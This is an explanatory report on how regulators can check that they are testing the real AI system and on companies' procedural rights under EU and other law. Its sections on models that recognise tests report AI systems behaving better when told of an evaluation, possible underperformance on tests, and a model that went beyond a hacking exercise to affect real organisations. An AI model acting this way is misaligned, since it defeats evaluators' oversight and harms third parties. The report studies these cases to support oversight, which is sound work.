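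Contag and colleagues concluded that Bosch had written the software and that the carmakers had set the values that activated it. The files the team examined didn't record who had asked for the function or approved it, so the code couldn't show which people knew. A software company's archive often records who added each line and when, so regulators have good reason to request the history along with the current version.

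Officials can learn much less about intent from a model's weights. A model can learn to favor a wealthy district from patterns in its training data without anyone noticing. To show that the provider knew about this bias and sold the tool anyway, officials need the provider's test reports and staff messages.

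## How can a regulator tell whether it was shown the real system?

Test results are useful to a regulator only if they come from the system that customers use. A company that recognises an inspector can treat them differently from everyone else. A model may also behave differently when a request looks like a test, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Volkswagen's engine software recognised tests by a fixed rule, but a language model can pick up clues from the wording of a question.

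### Uber's treatment of officials

In March 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber, the ride-hailing company, had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials enforcing local taxi laws and avoid giving them rides. The AI Incident Database reproduces the report, which four current and former employees supported with interviews and documents. According to the report, Greyball used data from Uber's app and other techniques, and Uber had used it since as early as 2014 in places such as Boston, Paris and South Korea. The company's legal team had approved it.

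Uber replied that it used the tool in cities that had not banned it, mainly to protect drivers from competitors who interfered with the service through the app, according to *Secret Uber software steers drivers from stings* (2017). Six days after the story appeared, Uber said it was banning use of the tool against regulators (KQED's *Uber Says It's Banning Use of 'Greyball' Tool to Foil Regulators*). Software that refuses service to fraudulent users has an innocent purpose, so an inspector who found it in the code wouldn't have proof that the company had misled anyone. The inspector would also need to know which users the company had marked, and why.

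In 2022 journalists published the Uber Files, a large leak of company documents. According to ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists that co-led the project, Uber gave some authorities a fake version of the app, in which the cars they ordered never arrived. When officials raided an office, executives could also use a "kill switch" to disconnect its computers from the company's servers. ICIJ lists raids in France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, India and Hungary. According to Fortune (2022), the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, personally ordered the use of the kill switch during a police raid in Amsterdam.

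The public learned of both cases from employees and leaked documents, about three years after Greyball began and later still in the second case. An official whose car doesn't arrive can't easily tell whether the company has recognised them or the driver has cancelled. Two officials on the same corner, one using an ordinary passenger's phone, would have had a better chance of telling which had happened.

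### Comparing an official account with an anonymous one

Officials can make the same comparison with an AI system by sending identical questions through an account the company knows is theirs and through one opened under a cover identity. A language model's answers vary by chance, so they need a statistical test to decide whether two sets of answers differ too much. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one to check whether companies that host open models serve the version the developer published. It works in four steps:

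1. Choose a set of questions, say 25, and collect ten answers to each from both accounts.
2. Compare every pair of answers to the same question, position by position, and calculate the share of positions where the text is identical.
3. Average this similarity for pairs within account A, pairs within account B, and pairs with one answer from each.
4. Combine the averages into a distance:

distance = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

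If both accounts reach the same model, answers from different accounts should be about as similar as answers from the same account, and the distance should be close to zero. If the similarity is 0.30 within each account but only 0.24 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12.

To find out whether chance could produce that distance, officials pool the 500 answers, split them at random into two groups of 250 and calculate the distance again. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the accounts probably lead to different systems.

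With ten answers per question, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting when the weights had been rounded to save money or a hidden watermark had been added to the text. Its power was much lower for the mildest rounding. When the researchers replaced one model with another, the test always detected the change, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it did so about three times in four.

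The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Every Perplexity service failed, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Every Together AI service passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, and states that the company knew nothing of the work before publication.

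Hosting companies often alter a model to cut costs, so these findings do not show that the 11 services deceived anyone. A regulator that found a similar difference between its own account and an anonymous one would have good reason to demand an explanation, but not yet proof of a breach. It would first have to rule out ordinary causes by using the same settings, language and subscription for both accounts and sending each question through both at nearly the same time.

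The choice of questions also affects what a test can detect. Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained a model a little further on computer code, and the test detected the change more than half the time using ordinary encyclopedia text. Retraining apparently leaves traces across many subjects. But a filter that acts only on questions about breaking into computers may leave no traces on other subjects, so officials who suspect that the system they were shown handles those questions differently have to ask some of them.

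### Newer tests and the meaning of a clean result

A test that finds no difference between two systems doesn't prove that they are the same. It may have missed a difference if it had few answers to compare, and a median power of 77.4% means that many real changes go undetected. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests for showing that two sources are equivalent, including some that need only samples from each. An equivalence test assumes that the sources differ by more than a chosen margin, and declares them equivalent only if there is enough evidence against that assumption. This suits a regulator that wants to certify that its account was genuine. Somebody still has to choose the margin, and a company will prefer a wide one.

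Other methods get more information from each answer but need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes the Rank-based Uniformity Test. An auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If both come from the same model, each rank should occur about equally often over many questions. The auditor needs a copy that reveals the probabilities behind its answers. The method is therefore easy to apply to an open model, but for a closed one officials would have to get the copy from its developer.

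*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to AI agents, which use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. It compares how often two services pick each tool in the same situation. This seems a sensible addition because two agents can write similar text but act differently, and regulators are usually worried about what an agent does.

### Comparing files and recomputing answers

If officials can reach the servers, they can check whether the weights they examined match the weights that serve customers by computing a hash of each file and comparing the two. If the hashes don't match, officials can't tell from them how much the files differ. Officials have to compute the deployed file's hash themselves, on the machines that serve customers. If the company supplies it, they know only that the company has such a file somewhere.

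Two different products can have identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted customers. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the same of their successors. A hash of the weights would be the same for both products, so officials should also compare the instructions, filters and settings.

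To check whether the weights they inspected produced the answers customers received, officials can rerun a random selection of logged customer requests through those weights and compare the results. For a language model, the log must include the random seed, the number that fixes its chance choices of words. Even then, small differences in calculation between chips can change a word. *DiFR* compares several methods, including checks based on a shared seed. These are stricter than the statistical tests because they test whether the model would have produced this particular answer, not just answers of this general kind.

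The company's logs may be incomplete or altered. Officials who have already used an anonymous account can check the logs against their own record of each question and answer. Missing or changed exchanges cast doubt on the rest of the log. If the records match, the log may also show which version and filters handled the anonymous account, and whether the official account got the same ones.

Cryptography could in principle give a stronger guarantee, because a company could attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin cite a 2022 experiment in which such a proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model. They considered the methods far too slow for large language models at the time. The company would also have to agree to use them.

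### What an outside auditor cannot detect

Suppose officials send 1,000 CVs to a hiring tool through an account that the vendor knows belongs to them. They would receive the same decisions whether or not the tool treated other customers differently. Sending more queries through that account wouldn't settle the question, because each one shows only how the tool treats that account. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, auditors that saw only yes-or-no predictions ran into a similar limit.

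A few altered answers can change the result of a test. Suppose the 1,000 CVs come from 500 younger and 500 older people, and the real tool selects 150 of the younger and 100 of the older. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.67, well under the US four-fifths threshold. If officials see 120 older applicants selected instead, the ratio is exactly 0.8, which meets the threshold, even though only 20 of the 1,000 answers differ from the real ones.

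Officials can sometimes use what they already know about the system, but this reveals only large differences. If the vendor advertises that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters 85% of the time, a much lower figure in the officials' test would suggest that they were not seeing the advertised product. But if the system they were shown differs from the real one on only 20 of 1,000 answers, the agreement rate changes by at most 2 percentage points. In a sample of that size, chance alone can move a rate of 85% by about 2.2 points in either direction.

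A second source of data works much better. If the 1,000 CVs belong to real applicants and the employer kept its original decisions, officials can resubmit some of the CVs through their own account and compare the results with those decisions. Since 2% of the answers differ, they need 149 randomly chosen CVs for a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch, by the earlier formula for rare faults. Among the 400 older applicants whom the employer recorded as rejected, 5% of the answers differ, so 59 CVs chosen at random from that group are enough.

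This calculation works only if the tool gives consistent answers and has not changed since the employer used it. If the vendor has updated it, a mismatch may have an innocent explanation, and officials need the version history to find out. The vendor should also be unable to edit the second source. An employer's own copy of the decisions is better than the vendor's, and applicants' rejection emails are better still, although they don't show scores.

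### Models that recognise a test

None of these comparisons helps if the model itself reacts to being tested, since it may react the same way to an official account and an anonymous one. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how such a model could mislead an evaluator by underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities or by presenting itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before release. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), which concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according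 to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

The figure shows that the model considered the possibility of a test almost every time. It doesn't show whether the model then behaved differently, or in which direction. There is also no comparison with ordinary use. If the model considered the same possibility in 90% of real tasks, that would hardly distinguish tests from real tasks.

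In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checked whether awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, judging by the model's internal activity, this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

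*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an added sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's result should worry a regulator because the model behaved better when it was told about the test. But the experiment covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It also doesn't show what the model does when it only suspects a test.

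Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in real use.

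Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in this kind of test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Officials can make their tests more realistic by using requests from real customers, with personal details removed, and can check the results against logs of ordinary use. With access to the model's internal activity, they could also train simple classifiers, called probes, to find test questions that the model represents as artificial, and then replace them. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B that could separate test questions from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.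 A probe shows only that the information is present inside the model, so officials would still have to measure whether behaviour changes.

### When secrecy is worth more than access

The checks need quite different legal powers. In the EU they would rest on these provisions:

| Check | AI system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare official and anonymous accounts | Samples under a cover identity: Article 14(4)(j) of the 2019 product regulation | Official access under Article 92 of the AI Act; no express power to use a cover identity |
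| Compare hashes of weights | Unclear, because Article 74 of the AI Act doesn't mention weights | Access to weights and hosting infrastructure in an evaluation |
| Recompute logged answers | Logs under Article 14(4)(a), plus a working copy of the system | Logs under Article 91, plus access under Article 92 |
| Compare with a customer's records | Information from the deployer: Article 14(4)(a) | Records held by the provider: Article 91 |
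| Probe for recognition of tests | Unclear, for the same reason as hashes | Access to weights or internal states in an evaluation |

If officials suspect that a company treats them differently, an anonymous account is probably more useful than deeper access, because it is cheap and gives them something the company did not prepare for them. The Commission's power to have access logs disabled is no substitute, because the provider can't follow the tests but can still know whose account it is. An anonymous account also doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI was left out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

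Using a false name does little when a model can detect tests, because it only hides the tester from the company. Deeper access is more useful for such a model. Officials also need deeper access to inspect any model before its release, or a model such as Mythos, which an anonymous customer can't buy. For a hiring tool, officials can get similar secrecy without a false name by working through an employer, as described earlier.

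Officials should also collect a first set of anonymous answers before asking for an account of their own, because the company will then know they are interested and may look for other accounts they are using. Once the official account is open, they should repeat the same questions through both accounts. If the anonymous answers change just after the request, the earlier set will show what customers were getting before the company knew.

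## What rights does a company keep over its secrets and against the findings?

By the time officials are satisfied that they have tested the real system, they may hold its source code, its developers' messages and the records of thousands of job applicants. A company can seldom withhold all of this material, but it has firmer rights over how officials use it, and a right to reply before they decide against the company. It is much less clear how a company can reply to a test that nobody can repeat.

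### Trade secrets and copyright

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that people in the field don't generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of a closed model and the scoring rules of the applicant-ranking tool would normally qualify.

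Anyone may learn a secret by observing, testing or taking apart a product that is available to the public or that they lawfully possess. A contract can remove this freedom, and the terms of service of hosted AI systems often include clauses meant to do so. Under the directive, acquiring a secret is also lawful wherever EU or national law requires or allows it, and the 2019 product regulation allows authorities to reverse-engineer samples. An official could therefore safely run an experiment that might get an independent researcher sued, but must still keep the secret afterwards.

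Copyright law is more restrictive. Under the EU's software directive, a lawful user may observe, study and test a program while running it, and no contract can take that right away. Decompiling a program, which means translating its machine-readable form back into something like source code, generally needs the copyright holder's permission. One exception allows decompiling to make other programs work with it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed another in *Top System v Belgium* (2021), holding that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, as far as the repair requires and subject to the contract. In that case SELOR, the Belgian government's recruitment office, had decompiled part of some software it licensed to disable a faulty function. The case concerned the original 1991 directive, but SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs*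 (2021) notes that the relevant provisions of the current 2009 directive are the same in substance.

The copyright exceptions for repairing a program and for connecting another program to it don't mention regulators, and an official looking for a hidden age filter is doing neither. The official probably doesn't need an exception, because the power to reverse-engineer samples would be of little use for software if any manufacturer could block it by invoking copyright. A provider could reply that the power covers only techniques that copyright law already permits, and the question seems untested in court. It rarely arises for a hosted system, because officials who only send queries don't copy the program.

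### What officials must do with secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep what they learn confidential, explicitly including source code. They may request only "strictly necessary" data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*).

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favours companies, because regulators must meet a high standard while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming secrecy. That seems to overstate companies' legal rights. Article 78 limits what authorities may ask for, but it gives a company no right to refuse a necessary request because the answer is secret. The argument is more plausible as a prediction of what will happen in practice, since a company can dispute the necessity of every item and a small authority may give up.

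Other authorities may see the material. Bodies that enforce equality law can ask a market surveillance authority for documents they need, and the Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. But the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says that officials may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Officials investigating X as a platform, for example, couldn't pass their file on Grok to the AI Office without the company's agreement.

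The duty to delete data can conflict with the need to keep evidence. The Commission has five years to fine the provider of a general-purpose model, and each investigative step restarts the period, up to ten years plus any time in court. The purpose for which officials obtained the data presumably includes defending a decision on appeal, so they can keep the evidence until the last appeal ends. That purpose does not justify keeping the thousands of irrelevant messages they copied with it.

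### Copying weights or examining them in place

A company can't recall its model weights once they are stolen. BSA (2026), an association of software companies whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, cites a report by the research organisation RAND that lists 38 ways attackers could try to steal a developer's weights. BSA argues that regulators contradict themselves when they require developers to guard weights strictly and also demand access to them, and that governments with weaker security would soon demand access too. It wanted the implementing regulation to drop access to weights and rely instead on logged API access, joint tests, or a secure environment where the developer keeps custody of the weights.

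The Commission kept access to weights in the final text, but the company doesn't have to hand over a copy to provide it. Evaluators could run their own programs on the company's servers and take away only the measurements. The test described earlier for whether a model uses race, for instance, would work just as well on those servers. The AI Act has a similar arrangement for police forces that provide their own high-risk systems. The technical documentation stays on police premises, and officials with security clearance can consult it there or obtain a copy.

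Because the company runs the machines, it could watch the tests or substitute other weights, although the hash checks and limits on logging described earlier reduce this risk. Copying the weights seems justified mainly when inspectors have a specific reason to think the company is interfering, or when the company can't provide suitable machines.

Outside experts are another possible source of leaks. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation ignored Article 78's cybersecurity duty and didn't require experts to delete data when their contracts ended. The final text applies Article 78's security and deletion rules to experts but doesn't adopt a fixed security standard. The Commission only has to assess an expert's security arrangements and take them into account.

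### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code, mainly to stop them from extracting technology from foreign companies in return for market access. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars a government from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using software. Regulators and courts can still order a company to preserve code and make it available for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. A regulator could therefore demand the code of a hiring tool it is investigating, but a rule requiring every foreign vendor to file its code before selling would probably breach the agreement.

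The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom has a broader ban and narrower exceptions. Article 207 exempts requirements by courts and competition authorities, and by regulators protecting "public safety with regard to users online". The last exception could cover a chatbot that helps people make weapons, but it is harder to apply to discrimination in recruitment. If the authority in Milan demanded the source code of a British hiring tool, the EU would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which allow some measures in the public interest. The agreement gives private companies no rights they can enforce in EU courts, so the British vendor couldn't refuse by citing Article 207, and its government would have to complain instead.

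Neither clause mentions weights, and because they aren't code that anyone wrote, an inspector might be able to demand them without touching either ban.

### Applicants' data, legal advice and confessions

A hiring tool's logs contain CVs and sometimes details of applicants' health. Data protection law doesn't entitle the company to withhold them, because it permits disclosures that another law requires. Officials should still take no more than they need, for example by having the company replace names with codes before handing them over. Data on ethnicity is harder to handle. Regulation 2026/1744 lets more providers and deployers use sensitive data to look for bias, but its preamble doesn't extend this permission to authorities. An authority that wants to add ethnicity to a set of logs may need a basis in national law, or it could have the provider run the analysis and then check the results.

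Confidential legal advice is the main category of document that a company can withhold entirely. In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), the Court of Justice protected a company's correspondence with independent lawyers about its defence, provided the lawyers were qualified in a member state. *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) confirmed that advice from a company's own legal department is not protected in Commission inspections. A Californian developer might therefore be unable to withhold from the Commission either its in-house lawyers' memo on a failed safety test or its American law firm's advice. National authorities follow their own countries' rules, some of which protect more legal advice.

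A company can seldom protect a bad test result by having outside lawyers commission the test. The EU courts protect preparatory documents only if the company drew them up exclusively to get legal advice for its defence, and a provider has to test for bias whether or not it wants legal advice.

Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission can compel a company to state facts and hand over existing documents, even if they prove a breach, but it can't compel answers that amount to admitting one. Officials could make the provider say which filters were active on 3 March and who approved them, but not whether it had set out to exclude older applicants. *Orkem* is a competition case, but the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 requires the AI Office to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the same limit very probably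 applies.

An order to run a new test on the system falls somewhere in between, because it creates evidence that didn't exist before. It is probably closer to a breath test than to a forced confession, though the company might argue otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights treats a breath test differently from a statement because the result doesn't depend on what the suspect chooses to say.

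### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a national authority's paired tests show that the applicant-ranking tool marks people down for living in a poor district. The authority secures its records and tells the provider to keep the version it tested. A second official repeats the test, preferably with new CVs, to rule out a mistake in the first set. The authority then tells the provider what it found and what it intends to order. Under Article 18 of the European Union's 2019 product regulation, the provider has at least ten working days to respond. The authority must state the exact grounds for its final decision and explain how to appeal. If the matter is too urgent, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

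The procedure differs when the AI Office or the Commission is in charge:

| | National authority, AI system | AI Office, AI system | Commission, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to reply | 10 working days | 10 working days | 21 days |
| Form of the reply | Set by national law | Not specified | In writing, up to 50 pages plus evidence |
| Access to the file | Set by national law | On negotiated terms | Redacted documents for the company; the full file for named outsiders |
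| Appeal | National courts | EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | Same |

For AI systems, the Office must also set out its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, and if the Office accepts them and makes them binding, the case can end without a ruling on whether the test was right. If the Office finds a breach, it may charge the company for the full cost of the investigation, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75d* requires it to publish the decision.

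Ten working days are normally two weeks, the same as the 14 days the Commission first proposed for general-purpose models. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and two months in complex cases, in line with competition law. The final deadline is 21 days, but the Commission can set a longer one or extend it on request.

Whether three weeks are enough depends mostly on how many answers people have to read. A provider can send its own model 30,000 queries in about a day. If a reviewer needs a minute for each answer, checking them takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A dozen reviewers could finish in just over a week, but a small provider may not have that many people available.

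### Seeing the evidence through outside experts

A provider can't respond to a test's results without knowing how the evaluators ran it. Once the provider receives the preliminary findings, Article 8 of the European Commission's implementing regulation on general-purpose models entitles it to every document they mention, with other people's secrets removed. The article also lets a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, named in advance by the provider, see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers and correspondence.

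These outsiders must not be employees of the provider or tell it what they read. If they join the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must inform the Commission. They have one week to ask the Commission to release a redacted version of a document to the provider. The Commission will do so only in exceptional cases, when that version is essential to the provider's defence.

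The arrangement comes from competition cases, where a file may contain rivals' prices and an outside economist can analyse them as well as anyone. It suits AI less well, because the engineers who trained a model are often the people best able to explain a strange output. If the Commission kept its test questions secret so that it could reuse them, the outside expert could read them but couldn't ask an engineer to run them. The Commission would do better to disclose the questions behind its findings and write new ones for the next evaluation.

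The exclusion of internal papers could also hide evidence that helps the provider. If Commission staff ran the tests, they might classify an unsuccessful first round as internal, while the same article lets them disclose anything they need to prove a breach. A merger case suggests that the courts would object. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model it had changed without showing UPS the final version. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that this justified annulling the decision, because UPS might have defended itself better if it had seen the final model. By the same reasoning, evaluators who change their questions or marking rules after the preliminary findings should send the provider the new version.

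A provider may also need protection from disclosure when its documents are part of someone else's case. The Commission can require the provider to justify each claim of secrecy separately, and may treat the material as non-confidential if it doesn't. If the Commission rejects a claim, the provider has one week to object, and the Commission can then order disclosure at least a week later. CCIA Europe wanted longer periods for large sets of documents, but the final text doesn't specifically provide them.

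The regulation does not expressly protect complainants' identities. Uuk had asked for this protection because a small company that builds its product on a large developer's model may fear losing access if it complains. The Commission can probably treat a complainant's name as confidential, but the developer's outside lawyers would normally see it.

### The argument over stronger safeguards

Industry's main complaint is that a provider of a general-purpose model can defend itself only in writing. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent officer to settle procedural disputes, as in competition cases, but the final regulation provides neither. The Commission argues in the preamble that short written replies reconcile efficiency with the right to be heard.

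The 50-page limit is fairly generous. At the maximum density the regulation allows, 50 pages hold close to 40,000 words, and evidence in annexes doesn't count. A hearing would help more than extra pages. Disputes about AI tests often depend on judgement calls, such as whether the evaluators gave the model a fair chance or counted a vague answer as dangerous, and the provider's experts could settle some of them by questioning the evaluators for an afternoon.

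CCIA Europe also objected that the Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market without hearing the provider first. It argued that the AI Act allows such measures only for AI systems, and asked the Commission at least to require a "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk supported the power because a fault in a general-purpose model can spread quickly to every product built on it. The final text keeps the power and adds no hearing. The risk of rapid spread justifies acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why the provider shouldn't get one soon afterwards, as manufacturers of ordinary products such as toasters do under the 2019 regulation.

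### Answering a test whose results vary

A provider that reruns a disputed test on a language model will almost certainly get different answers. What this proves depends on the accusation. If the law forbids an output altogether, one well-recorded example shows that the system produced it, and later clean answers, however many, don't refute that. If the accusation is that the provider understated how often something happens, its own results matter a great deal.

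Suppose evaluators sent 3,000 questions to a model and got 12 answers that gave real help with a cyberattack, and the provider's rerun produced only 4. The rerun would not rebut the finding, because chance could explain the gap. If both tests had the same underlying rate, each of the 16 harmful answers would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. The sensible estimate combines the tests, which gives 16 in 6,000, or about 0.27%. If the provider had found none, the chance of such an uneven split would be about one in 2,000, and the two sides would need to look for a difference in the model version, the settings or the marking.

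To have a fair chance to reply to the findings, the provider needs the complete set of questions and answers, including the harmless ones, with the settings and the marking rules. The provider must be equally open, because Article 7 requires its evidence to be complete and not misleading. For example, it shouldn't run the test five times and submit only the best result.

Under one of the regulation's technical rules, the Commission treats a digital document as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". A faithful record of a model's help with a cyberattack may contain these, so it could count as not received. The Commission must let the sender fix the problem, so the two would have to agree on a safe way to deliver the file.

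### When the tested version no longer exists

None of this works if the provider has withdrawn the version that the officials tested. Under Article 75a(6) in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office can issue retention orders, which could presumably cover the AI system itself. The 2019 regulation doesn't list such an order among the powers that national authorities must have. The implementing regulation on general-purpose models doesn't mention one either, although the Commission could try to make retention a condition of its access decision. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical file for ten years, but the file only describes the model and can't be used to run queries on it.

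An authority can still use the results of a test that nobody can repeat, because the 2019 regulation lets it rely on evidence in any format. However, a court may give those results little or no weight. In *Steffensen* (2003), German officials took samples of a manufacturer's food from shops, and the manufacturer had no chance to get the second analysis it was entitled to under EU law. The Court of Justice told the national court to exclude the results if using them would make the proceedings unfair. A provider could likewise argue for exclusion if an authority tested its chatbot under a cover identity and disclosed the answers a year later, when that version was no longer available.

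The comparison is limited because the food manufacturer couldn't have saved the shop's samples, whereas an AI provider decides whether to keep an old version. It seems fair that whoever could have prevented the loss should bear it. If the authority never asked the provider to keep the version, the authority should have to prove its case from its own records and give the provider the benefit of any real doubt. If the provider deleted the version after being ordered to keep it, the provider shouldn't be able to complain that it can't repeat the test.

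Keeping an old version is also risky when the provider withdrew it because it was dangerous. The provider can store the weights offline, give the authority a hash of them, and load them again only for a test that both sides attend.

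## What inspection powers do countries outside the EU have over AI?

Few countries outside the EU have inspection powers specifically for AI. South Korea's AI law lets officials enter a company's offices, and China requires providers of chatbots and similar services to cooperate with inspections. The United Kingdom, Japan and the United States mostly apply data protection, consumer and competition law to AI, so an inspector's powers depend on which of those laws the company may have broken.

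The table covers the main national powers. It leaves out criminal searches and the regulators of particular products, such as medical devices.

| | South Korea | China | United Kingdom | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Yes: AI law | Yes: police rules on network security | Yes: data protection, consumer and competition law | Not under the AI law; yes under data protection and competition law | Not the Federal Trade Commission |
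| Without notice | If a warning would put evidence at risk | AI rules don't mention notice | On suspicion, or with a warrant | In competition cases | No |
| Test remotely | No express power | Yes, before launch | The company runs the test, in some sectors | No express power | If the developer agrees |
| Obtain the system covertly | No express power | No express power | Test purchases under consumer law | No express power | Yes, as an ordinary customer |
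| See code or weights | Perhaps, as documents | Perhaps, as "technical support" | Probably, if the system uses personal data | Not under the AI law | Through a demand that a court can enforce |
| Used on AI so far | Data protection checks | Tests before launch | Mostly voluntary audits | Guidance and requests | Demands for information, voluntary tests |

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the Ministry of Science and ICT carry out "fact-finding investigations", in which officials can enter a company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents. According to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), the ministry can investigate only if it learns of a breach, suspects one or receives a complaint. Investigations can cover the labelling of AI-generated content, how companies manage risks from the largest systems,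 and the safety of "high-impact" AI, roughly the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category.

Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, but officials can visit without warning if notice might lead the company to destroy evidence.

Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reports that the ministry added the entry power on 21 November 2024, the same day a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill. The ministry said it wanted the power to deal with problems such as deepfake crimes. One lawmaker's aide objected that the state could now investigate companies "whenever it wants". That only slightly overstates the power, because a complaint is enough to start an investigation.

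Startups worried about this. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that, at a meeting with the ministry in April 2025, one founder's representative said a malicious complaint could destroy a company with no legal team. The ministry then proposed to let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence or the complaint was improper, according to Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The exception for improper complaints helps only if officials can recognise a malicious complaint before they investigate it.

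The ministry has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for US exporters. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act* lists the exceptions as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. The ministry will therefore make little use of its entry power until at least January 2027.

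Even after that, the ministry may be unable to inspect many of the people who decide how an AI system works in practice. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) explains that the ministry's guidelines treat an employer with a hiring tool as a "user" whom the law protects. The duties fall on the developer and any company that resells the tool. In the applicant-ranking example, officials could visit the software company but not the employer that had set an age filter. They might have no reason to visit even the software company, because the guidelines count hiring as high-impact only when it is fully automated, and a recruiter still reads the ranked list. The article argues that the statute's wording fits employers better than resellers. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could eventually agree.

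The duties for the largest systems apply only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that also use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad effects on people's safety or rights. According to the same article, no Korean model reaches the threshold and probably only a few American ones do. Large foreign developers without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country, but officials who visited the representative would probably find little.

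The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Shin & Kim list three grounds for it: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative, and ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach. Refusing to admit officials is not on the list. A large developer could therefore see little financial risk in refusing, though the ministry might still order it to suspend the service.

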